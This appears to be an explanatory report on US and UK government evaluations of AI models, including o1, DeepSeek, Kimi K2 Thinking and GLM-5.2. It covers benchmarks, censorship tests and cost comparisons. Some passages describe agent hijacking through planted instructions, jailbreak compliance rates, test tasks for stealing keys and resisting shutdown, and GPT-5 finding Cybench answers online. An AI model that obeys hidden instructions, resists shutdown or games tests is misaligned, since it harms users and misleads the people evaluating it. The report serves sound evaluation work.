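Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the American tests. They gave US AISI their opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform in real operations, but the report does not include their conclusions.

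### Biological capabilities

US AISI repeated its LAB-Bench tests of practical research skills, with help from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. o1 did about as well as human experts on tables from research papers and worse on figures, protocols, cloning, and DNA and protein sequences. Software tools raised its sequence score substantially, to close to the experts' level. UK AISI again withheld its biology results.

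This test was more informative than the one in November, partly because US AISI asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most common answer. By this measure, o1 matched the experts, so a user who repeats a question could get noticeably better help than one who asks it once. However, the test was small, and the cost kept US AISI from repeating it on the 600 sequence questions.

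US AISI also tested how much the multiple-choice format had helped the models by rewriting 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply their own answers. Scores generally fell on four of the five question types. The exception was counting the fragments produced by cutting a DNA sequence, where the answer options give little help. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a copied stretch of DNA. The multiple-choice scores therefore overstate the models' precision, though errors that small may matter little in a laboratory.

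None of this measured uplift, and US AISI remained uncertain how o1's scores translated into real-world risk.

### Software and AI development

On MLAgentBench, where an agent tries to improve a machine learning program, o1 scored almost the same on average as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet. o1 led slightly when US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. On a task to make a language model run faster, it scored 41%, compared with 14% for the next-best model. US AISI describes nine tasks, but its detailed results leave out one on house prices, and the published averages match those of the other eight.

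The reference models' scores also changed between reports. The older Sonnet averaged 46% in November and 30% in December, although the model had not changed, so it is unsafe to compare scores across the two reports.

In UK AISI's tests, o1 was well behind the upgraded Sonnet at software engineering and about level with the best models at general reasoning. Some of the software gap probably comes from the faults in the early version. In one group of tasks, where the agent had to use tools that might be broken and work out when not to trust them, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the upgraded Sonnet 72%. That difference accounts for about seven of the 17 points between their software scores. On questions that required web browsing and several steps of reasoning, o1 did better than all the reference models. UK AISI considered o1's results fairly strong given the faults.

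Two tasks in the "software and AI development" domain also test abilities relevant to cybercrime and autonomy. One asked the agent to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys. o1 succeeded in 30% of its attempts, half the upgraded Sonnet's rate. The other asked the agent to ensure that a program would still write a certain value to a file after the agent had been shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of its attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. These tasks measure whether a model can carry out such instructions, not whether it would steal keys or resist shutdown on its own.

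### Why the safeguard tests disappeared

The same institutes published the two joint reports 29 days apart, so the change is hard to attribute to a change in mission, at least for UK AISI. UK AISI named safeguards among the targets of its evaluations in a review of its first year, and in February 2025 it still listed their effectiveness on its website as something it assessed.

The tests that the White House memorandum of October 2024 required of US AISI did not include the strength of safeguards. Between the two reports, US AISI also announced a taskforce on national security testing, whose members, according to NIST, included experts from defense, energy, health and intelligence bodies. Both developments could have pushed US AISI toward testing capabilities, but they would not explain why UK AISI dropped safeguard testing too.

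The institutes may have tested safeguards and kept the results private, but this seems unlikely. The report states that UK AISI withheld its biology findings, but it has no such notice about safeguards. The institutes' earlier summary of the Claude tests also listed red teaming as one of four methods, and the o1 summary lists only the other three.

OpenAI's agreement with US AISI is another possible cause. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI together in August 2024 and described both as giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The practical terms of each test may have differed, but none of these documents suggests that OpenAI objected to safeguard tests.

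A shortage of time has more support as an explanation. Both reports mention a limited period of access without giving its length, but faults in o1 forced staff to run the full set of tests twice. UK AISI cited time constraints as a reason it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. It also did not repeat the November exercise in which experts worked with the model on difficult hacking challenges. However, US AISI had time to rewrite biology questions and double the number of attempts on MLAgentBench, so even if time was short, the institutes chose to use it for testing capabilities.

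A lack of ready tests is a weaker explanation. US AISI and UK AISI already had their sets of harmful requests and a program for grading the answers. Their main jailbreak might have worked poorly on another developer's model, but they could still have tried the public ones they had used on Claude.

The best-supported explanation for the lack of safeguard tests is that the institutes received a version of o1 without its full protections. Testing that version's safeguards would have revealed little about the public version. Unlike the o1 report, the Claude report doesn't include a warning about missing protections. But the institutes never gave this explanation themselves, and the causation could be reversed. They may have already decided to test only capabilities, in which case a less protected model would have suited them because it would refuse fewer tasks.

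Because of this omission, OpenAI's own tests were the main published evidence on o1's safeguards at launch. OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card that o1 and related models resisted known jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attacks from the research literature. The card mentions the government tests in one sentence, without giving their results.

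## DeepSeek, September 2025: security, censorship and competition

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The same instructions called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. A separate part of the plan called for national security evaluations. According to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the suggested subjects included biosecurity, malign foreign influence and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States.

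On September 30, CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, its first report on specific models. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights (their parameters). The July instruction concerned only political alignment, which takes up about three of the report's 69 pages. The rest covers performance, cost, security and adoption, in line with the tasks Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI in June.

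### Models and access

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1 (January 2025), R1-0528 (a May 28 update) and V3.1 (August). All three were already public, so this was a post-release evaluation with no launch date to meet. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own systems instead of using DeepSeek's online service. It therefore needed no agreement with the developer.

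The results aged quickly. In the same week as the report, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, a newer model that CAISI had not tested (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025).

CAISI compared DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The other three run on their developers' servers, so their security results may reflect protections that the companies add around the model, while DeepSeek's results come from the model alone.

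The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The table gives the main scores from NIST's summary, Ticong's article and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges solved) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults fixed) | V3.1: 55% | 63–67% |
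| Hijacked agent tries to steal login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% |
| Complies with malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Repeats Communist Party talking points, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeats Communist Party talking points, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

### Performance, including cyber

V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, but the best US model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber. By the scores above, the best US models solved about a fifth more SWE-bench tasks and about 85% more Cybench challenges than V3.1. Tom's Hardware reported that American models are generally 20% to 80% better, but Daily Security Review gives that range only for software and cyber tasks, and describes smaller gaps in question answering and some knowledge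 tests. The other performance tests included mathematics contests and the GPQA science questions.

Cybench also appears in both 2024 reports. V3.1's 40% lies between the two scores US AISI gave o1 in December 2024, 34.5% for an average single attempt and 45% for ten attempts. DeepSeek's best model was therefore roughly as good at hacking as a leading American model from the previous year. The comparison can't be exact because the agent software and the number of attempts affect the scores.

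GPT-5's measured lead in cyber may be slightly too large. In a later review of cheating in its agent tests, NIST found three cases where GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. It found no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. If those three solutions counted toward GPT-5's published score, they raised it by at most 7.5 percentage points, so most of the 34-point gap remains.

CAISI's scores were sometimes lower than those the developers reported, especially in software engineering. CAISI attributed the differences to the agent software, the tools available, limits on the length of the model's work, and chance. The same factors affect any comparison between countries' models, although CAISI tested all of them itself.

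### Cost

NIST's press release states that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable US models, a claim based on one pair of models. The US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across the 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5-mini.

CAISI measured the cost of completing the tasks, including retries and tool use. This is more useful than a list price because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or more attempts. CAISI chose the pair for their similar performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The result doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper, and it doesn't apply to GPT-5 or Opus 4. It also didn't hold for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST reported in 2026 was cheaper than its American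 counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

### Agent hijacking

Neither of the 2024 reports tested agent hijacking. CAISI's method builds on AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each setting has its own tools, such as one for sending email. While doing an ordinary task for a user, the agent comes across an attacker's hidden instructions, and the test records whether the agent follows them. According to NIST, CAISI had earlier tried the method on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

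Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, even though R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details.

However, "US frontier models" here means only GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI's full report states that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded the robustness of all DeepSeek models", so the best DeepSeek model could have been as secure as gpt-oss. Some of the gap may therefore be between the most expensive closed models and cheaper open ones, rather than between American and Chinese models.

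The figure is also a ratio with a small denominator. If US models follow 4% of malicious instructions, a change of one or two percentage points would alter the ratio considerably. The separate rates are more informative, because an agent that gives away login codes in 37% of attacks is unsafe to use with untrusted material whatever the US rate is. Not all Chinese models share this weakness. NIST's *CAISI Assessment Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that public attacks never hijacked that model in tests.

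### Jailbreaking

CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique to send the models openly malicious requests, including ones about harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, while the US reference models responded to 8%. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for US models on requests such as phishing and malware.

These figures apply only to malicious requests that include a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's models may answer fewer than 94% of malicious requests made without it, and a skilled attacker who tried other techniques might get American models to answer more than 8%.

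Gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted the technique too, so this gap is harder than the hijacking gap to explain as a difference between open and closed models. Still, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so DeepSeek's weakness only saves an attacker that work. The weakness matters more to a business that runs a DeepSeek model behind its own chatbot, because the chatbot's users can write prompts but can't change the model.

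Ten months before the DeepSeek evaluation, UK AISI's main jailbreak got the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 78% of harmful requests in a single attempt. The two evaluations used different jailbreaks and requests, but in their vulnerability to jailbreaks, the leading American models of late 2024 may have been much closer to DeepSeek's models than to the US models of September 2025.

### How the censorship test works

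No standard test existed for censorship by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), so CAISI made its own. The test has four steps.

1. CAISI wrote or collected 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. The questions are free-response, meaning that the model writes an answer instead of choosing one from a list.
2. The questions are paired with "narrative flags", which mark particular CCP talking points that an answer might repeat. The target is claims that are, in NIST's words, "inaccurate and misleading".
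3. Each model answers the questions, and CAISI checks the answers against the flags.
4. The score is the average percentage of talking points with which the model's answers agree. If a question had four talking points and an answer repeated one of them, that answer would score 25%.

NIST gave this definition of the score in its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for the method. Ticong describes the same figures as percentages of responses, which is a slightly different measure. CAISI has since added more questions and flags, so its later scores are not directly comparable with these.

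Choosing the talking points requires judging both that the CCP promotes a claim and that the claim is wrong or misleading. Both judgments are easy when the claim denies well-documented events, but the second can be political when the claim concerns a territorial dispute or a foreign government's motives. NIST states that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but the press release doesn't name the partners.

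### What the censorship score shows

The press release reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the US models did. V3.1 repeated about twice as many of these narratives as the US models in English, and at least four times as many in Chinese.

Chance might explain part of the difference in English. With 190 questions, the standard error on a score of 5% could be as high as 1.6 percentage points, and V3.1 was only 2 or 3 points above the US models. The gap in Chinese is much too large to be explained by chance. Even so, V3.1's answers in Chinese agreed with only about one in eight of the talking points.

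Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the slant must be in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website, so a company that downloads V3.1 and runs it in another country gets it too. People who use DeepSeek's own service may face more censorship than CAISI measured. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which R1 was asked in Chinese, through DeepSeek's service, to comment on 646 sensitive topics. In some cases the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

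The score also covers only part of censorship. By the published definition, a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would add nothing to its score, because it repeats no talking points. *R1dacted* (2025), which counts refusals directly, tested DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V3.1, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 censored its answers to 1,344 of them, about 13%. The test ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud service, which is further evidence that the censorship is in the model. The 13% is close to CAISI's 12% only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different behavior on different questions.

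DeepSeek's models may repeat the party's claims because DeepSeek trained them to, or because their training data contains a lot of Chinese state media. CAISI's test can't separate these causes, but there is some evidence of deliberate control. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was more strictly controlled than any earlier DeepSeek release. The model consistently answered sensitive questions about China with template responses that resembled official statements. Gradual drift in the training data probably wouldn't produce that pattern within a few months. R1-0528 was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted hijacking, so political control and security can increase together.

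A test with questions only about China can miss slant in answers about other subjects. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports an experiment that asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and Kimi in about a third. As in CAISI's test, the effect was weaker in English. *Guided Intelligence*, published in Sweden by the Psychological Defence Agency, reports subtler steering on subjects such as religion and culture in tests of models from ten companies linked to China. Both results suggest that CAISI's score underestimates the total influence on a model's answers.

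### Political bias or one government's narratives?

CAISI's test measures agreement with one government's narratives rather than political bias in general. A model could favor an American party, repeat misleading claims by the US government, or flatter its owner without raising its score.

The US models took the same test, which provides a baseline for judging whether 5% was high. But a comparable test of US models would measure how often their answers to questions about American history, politics and foreign policy repeated the US government's misleading claims. As of early December 2026, no item on NIST's list of CAISI publications appeared to describe such a test.

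The Action Plan addresses bias in American models through government purchasing. It calls for federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and President Trump signed an order on the subject, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the day the plan came out. The plan asks for published evaluations of Chinese models. American developers can lose contracts over bias, but they don't face a public score from CAISI.

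*Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more even-handed design, a benchmark of foreign policy decisions such as whether to escalate a crisis or intervene abroad. CSIS first applied it to seven models from American, French and Chinese developers, and later to DeepSeek-V3, which tended toward hawkish recommendations. The benchmark measures preferences and doesn't use a list of one government's claims, so every model faces the same questions on equal terms. But it would be a poor replacement for CAISI's test because it can't detect whether a model repeats propaganda.

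CAISI had a legitimate reason to test for CCP narratives in particular, because Chinese law requires developers to censor their models and American law has no equivalent. That difference is a good reason to test Chinese models first, but it doesn't show that American models are free of slant. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, a model from Elon Musk's American company xAI.

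Uren also reports that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. This finding connects censorship to security more directly than CAISI's test does. If political training can make a model worse at unrelated work, it could harm users who never ask about politics.

### Adoption

The report's final subject is how widely people use Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks. That was about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month, if gpt-oss is the "U.S. open-weight baseline" that Ticong mentions. According to Daily Security Review, modified versions of Chinese models on public repositories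 outnumbered, by some measures, those of models from the main US providers combined.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and one copy can serve thousands of people. The starting month also matters, because R1 came out in January and made DeepSeek's models much more popular. But the OpenRouter figure is a better sign of use, and it supports the same conclusion.

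Adoption matters to risk because a weakness in a popular model affects more people. It also measures market share. The press release presents it as both, listing adoption among the areas where DeepSeek trails American developers and then warning that the use of Chinese models is growing fast.

### Risk, competition and Lutnick's statement

The hijacking and jailbreaking results concern risk, because a user of a hijacked DeepSeek agent could lose passwords or money, and a criminal could get help from a jailbroken model. The censorship result also concerns risk, but to public knowledge rather than security. The cost results and most of the performance scores concern competition, because doing worse at mathematics contests doesn't make a model dangerous to anyone who knows its limits.

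The interpretation of cyber scores changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 treated a high Cybench score as a possible warning, because it meant that the model could help attackers. The DeepSeek report treats V3.1's low score as a shortcoming and GPT-5's high score as an American success. Both interpretations are reasonable, since defenders need the same skills as attackers, but under the 2024 one, GPT-5 was the model in the DeepSeek report that most needed watching for cyber risk.

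Lutnick ignored these distinctions in his press release statement. He said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". He added that the weakness was more than technical and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, he said DeepSeek lagged most in cyber and software engineering, and drew the same conclusion.

CAISI's results support part of Lutnick's statement. V3.1 was well behind in those two domains, and DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack and jailbreak. The security results, which Lutnick did not mention, are the stronger evidence for his warning, because lagging performance does not make the models dangerous. His conclusion is also too broad, because he warned against foreign AI in general and CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company. CAISI says more cautiously that growing use of the models "may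 pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

Soon after the report came out, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Such a ban would need to rest on the security and censorship findings, or on the separate concern that DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China. CAISI tested local copies, so its results can't show whether the app does this.

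### Criticism of the method

The most detailed published criticism is *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, in which the developer Eric Hartford called the report a "political hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford makes uncensored open-weight models, so he has an interest in the dispute. NIST does not appear to have published a reply, but its report answers some of his objections.

Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data in DeepSeek's weights. The simulated agents stole login details because they followed instructions the testers had planted. He also rightly distinguishes DeepSeek's online service, which sends prompts to servers in China, from a local copy, which need not send data anywhere. But an attacker can still hijack a local copy and, if a company has given it access to email and passwords, use it against the company without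 any help from DeepSeek.

Hartford complained that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, but CAISI did include gpt-oss, which resisted the jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he may have had other techniques in mind. It is fair to object that one American open-weight model is a small sample. Results for Meta's Llama or France's Mistral would have shown whether DeepSeek was unusual.

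He also objected that CAISI did not test older American models, whose safeguards might have been just as weak. The 2024 tests of Claude largely support this objection. They also support his view that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak because the company spent less on safety training, though users face the same risk whatever the cause.

CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar results, and explained why it chose the two models. Hartford, however, wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that the report gave no methodology. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit by which developers usually charge.)

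His objection to private benchmarks is stronger, because outsiders can't repeat a test without its questions. But developers could train their models on published questions, and UK AISI gave a similar reason for keeping its methods confidential in 2024. The hijacking test is also based on AgentDojo, which is public, and outsiders can run Cybench and SWE-bench. The objection is strongest for the censorship test, where the choice of talking points matters most and the evaluator belongs to a rival government. The independent studies of DeepSeek make it very likely that the slant is real, but they don't confirm the fourfold figure.

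### The missing 2024 domains

Two of the four domains in the Claude report are missing from the DeepSeek report or much reduced. CAISI published no test of biological capabilities. Its jailbreaking test included some malicious requests about biology, but it measured whether the model would respond, not whether it could give an attacker real help. The DeepSeek report also doesn't cover AI development as a risk. It includes software engineering only as a measure of quality, and has no equivalent of the tests that required agents to improve machine learning programs. CAISI did test safeguards, which US AISI and UK AISI had left out of the o1 report.

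CAISI had the weights and could keep testing for as long as it liked, so limited access can't explain these gaps, though it might explain those for o1. CAISI also had a suitable test, since US AISI had already run LAB-Bench, the public biology benchmark, on several models. The subject was within CAISI's mission, as Lutnick had named biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities and the Action Plan had also listed biosecurity. CAISI may have run biology tests and kept the results private, or it may have judged that a model behind the American frontier would add little to the danger.

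The second reason is weaker than it looks. American developers can add filters to their own services and cut off users who seek help with weapons, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. A DeepSeek model with biological capabilities somewhat below GPT-5's could therefore pose the greater risk. Readers can't judge from the published report whether it does, even though the report covers the price of DeepSeek's models and how often they had been downloaded.

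## CAISI's later reports on Chinese models, from Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3

In the year after its DeepSeek report, CAISI published four more reports of its own on Chinese models, each narrower than that one. It tested all four models after their release and could run the weights itself, as it could with the earlier DeepSeek models, so limited access can't explain what the reports leave out.

The table compares the coverage of three of these reports with that of the DeepSeek report. It omits the fourth, on GLM-5.3, whose title names only cyber capabilities.

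| Subject | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software, science and mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Biological capabilities | No | No | No | No |
| Censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
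| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Cyber capability is the only risk domain that every report covers. Hijacking and safeguards were dropped for two reports and then restored, and no report after December 2025 covers censorship.

### Kimi K2 Thinking: censorship in four languages

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on December 12. CAISI judged that it was the most capable model from a Chinese developer when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

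Kimi K2 Thinking's ranking on cyber tasks depended on the benchmark. It solved 40% of the Cybench challenges, the same as V3.1 and less than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which solved 49.5%. On CVE-Bench, another set of hacking tasks, it scored 50.5%, ahead of gpt-oss at 42.2% and V3.1 at 36.7%. GPT-5 was well ahead on both benchmarks, but Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%.

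CAISI also repeated its censorship test, this time in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese speakers in any country would therefore see much more of this slant than people who use the model only in Spanish.

CAISI warned against comparing these scores with those from September, because it had since expanded the test. On the expanded test in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

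Download figures suggest that few people used the model at first. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

The report covers how the model discusses Chinese politics but has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or cost. A company that wanted to give the model access to its email could not learn from CAISI how easily an attacker could take control of the model.

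### DeepSeek V4 Pro: capability and cost

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its report on May 1. The report covers capability in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and the cost of using the model. It has no section on safeguards, hijacking, censorship or adoption, so readers of the 2025 report can't tell from it whether the new model is any better on security and censorship.

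CAISI has tested the security and safeguards of a DeepSeek V4 model, which it used for comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. If one of these reports omits a subject, that is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI never tested it.

### How CAISI estimates a lag in months

The V4 Pro report's main finding is that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI based its method on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. The theory uses students' answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

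Each model has a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted the capability levels to a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

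On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro multiplies its odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The same calculation for an easier and a harder task gives these results:

| Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
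|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |

A benchmark reveals little about the lag when all the models score near the maximum, because easy tasks barely distinguish them.

CAISI converted the scores into a lag in months by plotting them against the models' release dates and drawing a trend line through each country's leading models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. This lag doesn't predict how long DeepSeek will take to match the current frontier.

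The result also depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as the single test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points in cyber and 33 in abstract reasoning, but by an average of only 2 in mathematics. The average gap is 14 points across all nine benchmarks, but 20 if the benchmarks are first averaged within each domain. CAISI's weighting usefully limits how much three nearly solved mathematics tests can offset a large gap in cyber, but a different weighting could have produced a different number of months.

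A single capability level also can't describe a model that is strong in one domain and weak in another. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber capability separately, and found the model similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so these matches imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on other cyber tasks, which implies a cyber lag of four to seven months.

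The fall from eight months to six may not mean that Chinese developers were catching up. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 estimate do not cover abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's worst subjects. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share. GLM-5.2's only clear lead was in cyber, by 39% to 32%.

### Private benchmarks

The results of DeepSeek's own tests were much more favorable, with V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. Some of the difference comes from two non-public benchmarks. One is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built, where a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

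Eric Hartford's objection to the private tests in the DeepSeek report applies to both of these, since outsiders can't check the questions.

CAISI reported that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them for their results. It also said it ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, controlled the models' agent software and token budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the GPQA science questions to check for technical faults. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI handicapped the model or kept only the unflattering scores, but they don't rule out the possibility that the benchmarks favored American models from the start. The report also gives no date for the commitment.

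DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 16 points behind on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with gaps of 6 and 19 points. The larger gap on PortBench is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had prepared its model for the public tests. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

GLM-5.2's results are ambiguous in the same way. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

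V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test made up of 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI put V4 Pro's success rate at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The 32% is an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the challenges on V4 Pro and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

### The choice of cost comparison

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a single American model, as it had done for V3.1. This time it published its selection rule, which excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. The two models had similar overall scores, 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for V4 Pro. V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

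The rule makes this a demanding test of V4 Pro's value, because it excludes the expensive American models that would have made DeepSeek look cheapest. It also means customers can't use the result to estimate how much they would save by switching from GPT-5.5.

CAISI also limited the comparison to tasks that both models solved, so it doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. It left out PortBench because CAISI's method could not yet handle partial scores, and the abstract puzzles because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. That left seven of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

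DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input to V4 Pro as GPT-5.4 mini costs, but about a fifth as much for input that the system has already stored. This pricing would benefit an agent that rereads a long record at every step more than a user who asks a series of short, unrelated questions.

Whatever its limits, the comparison is evidence against the suspicion that CAISI publishes only results that favor American companies. CAISI had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings in September 2025, but in May 2026 it made DeepSeek's cost advantage one of three key findings.

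### GLM-5.2: the return of security tests

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. The report gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value as background, but has no results on cost, adoption or censorship. It returns to hijacking and safeguards, with more elaborate tests than in 2025.

To test for hijacking, CAISI built a private benchmark that simulates an office. The agent works with email, calendar entries and documents, any of which may contain an attacker's instructions. CAISI started with 31 public attacks and used a separate set of examples to choose the best one for each model and situation, much as a real attacker would practice first. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

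CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it supports a ranking of the models better than a general claim that GLM-5.2 is secure.

CAISI's two tests of GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards gave very different results. In one, CAISI sent 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a network's defenses. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In the other, the model never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into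 working attacks.

The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. The ExploitBench tasks don't mention a criminal purpose, and security professionals do the same work legitimately. A safeguard that responds mainly to obvious malice won't stop criminals who describe their work neutrally.

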